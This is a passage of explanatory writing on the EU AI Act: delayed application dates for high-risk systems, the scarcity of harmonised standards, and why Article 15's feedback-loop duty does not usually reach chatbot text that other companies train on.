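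The rule doesn't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and, among other changes, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

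Developers also have little official guidance on how to comply. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 15 does not cover most of the loop through the web. General-purpose models, which include large language models, have their own chapter of the Act that has applied since August 2025. If text from one company's chatbot ends up online and another company trains on it, the Article 15 duty would not normally apply to either company, because neither is running a high-risk system that keeps learning from its own output.
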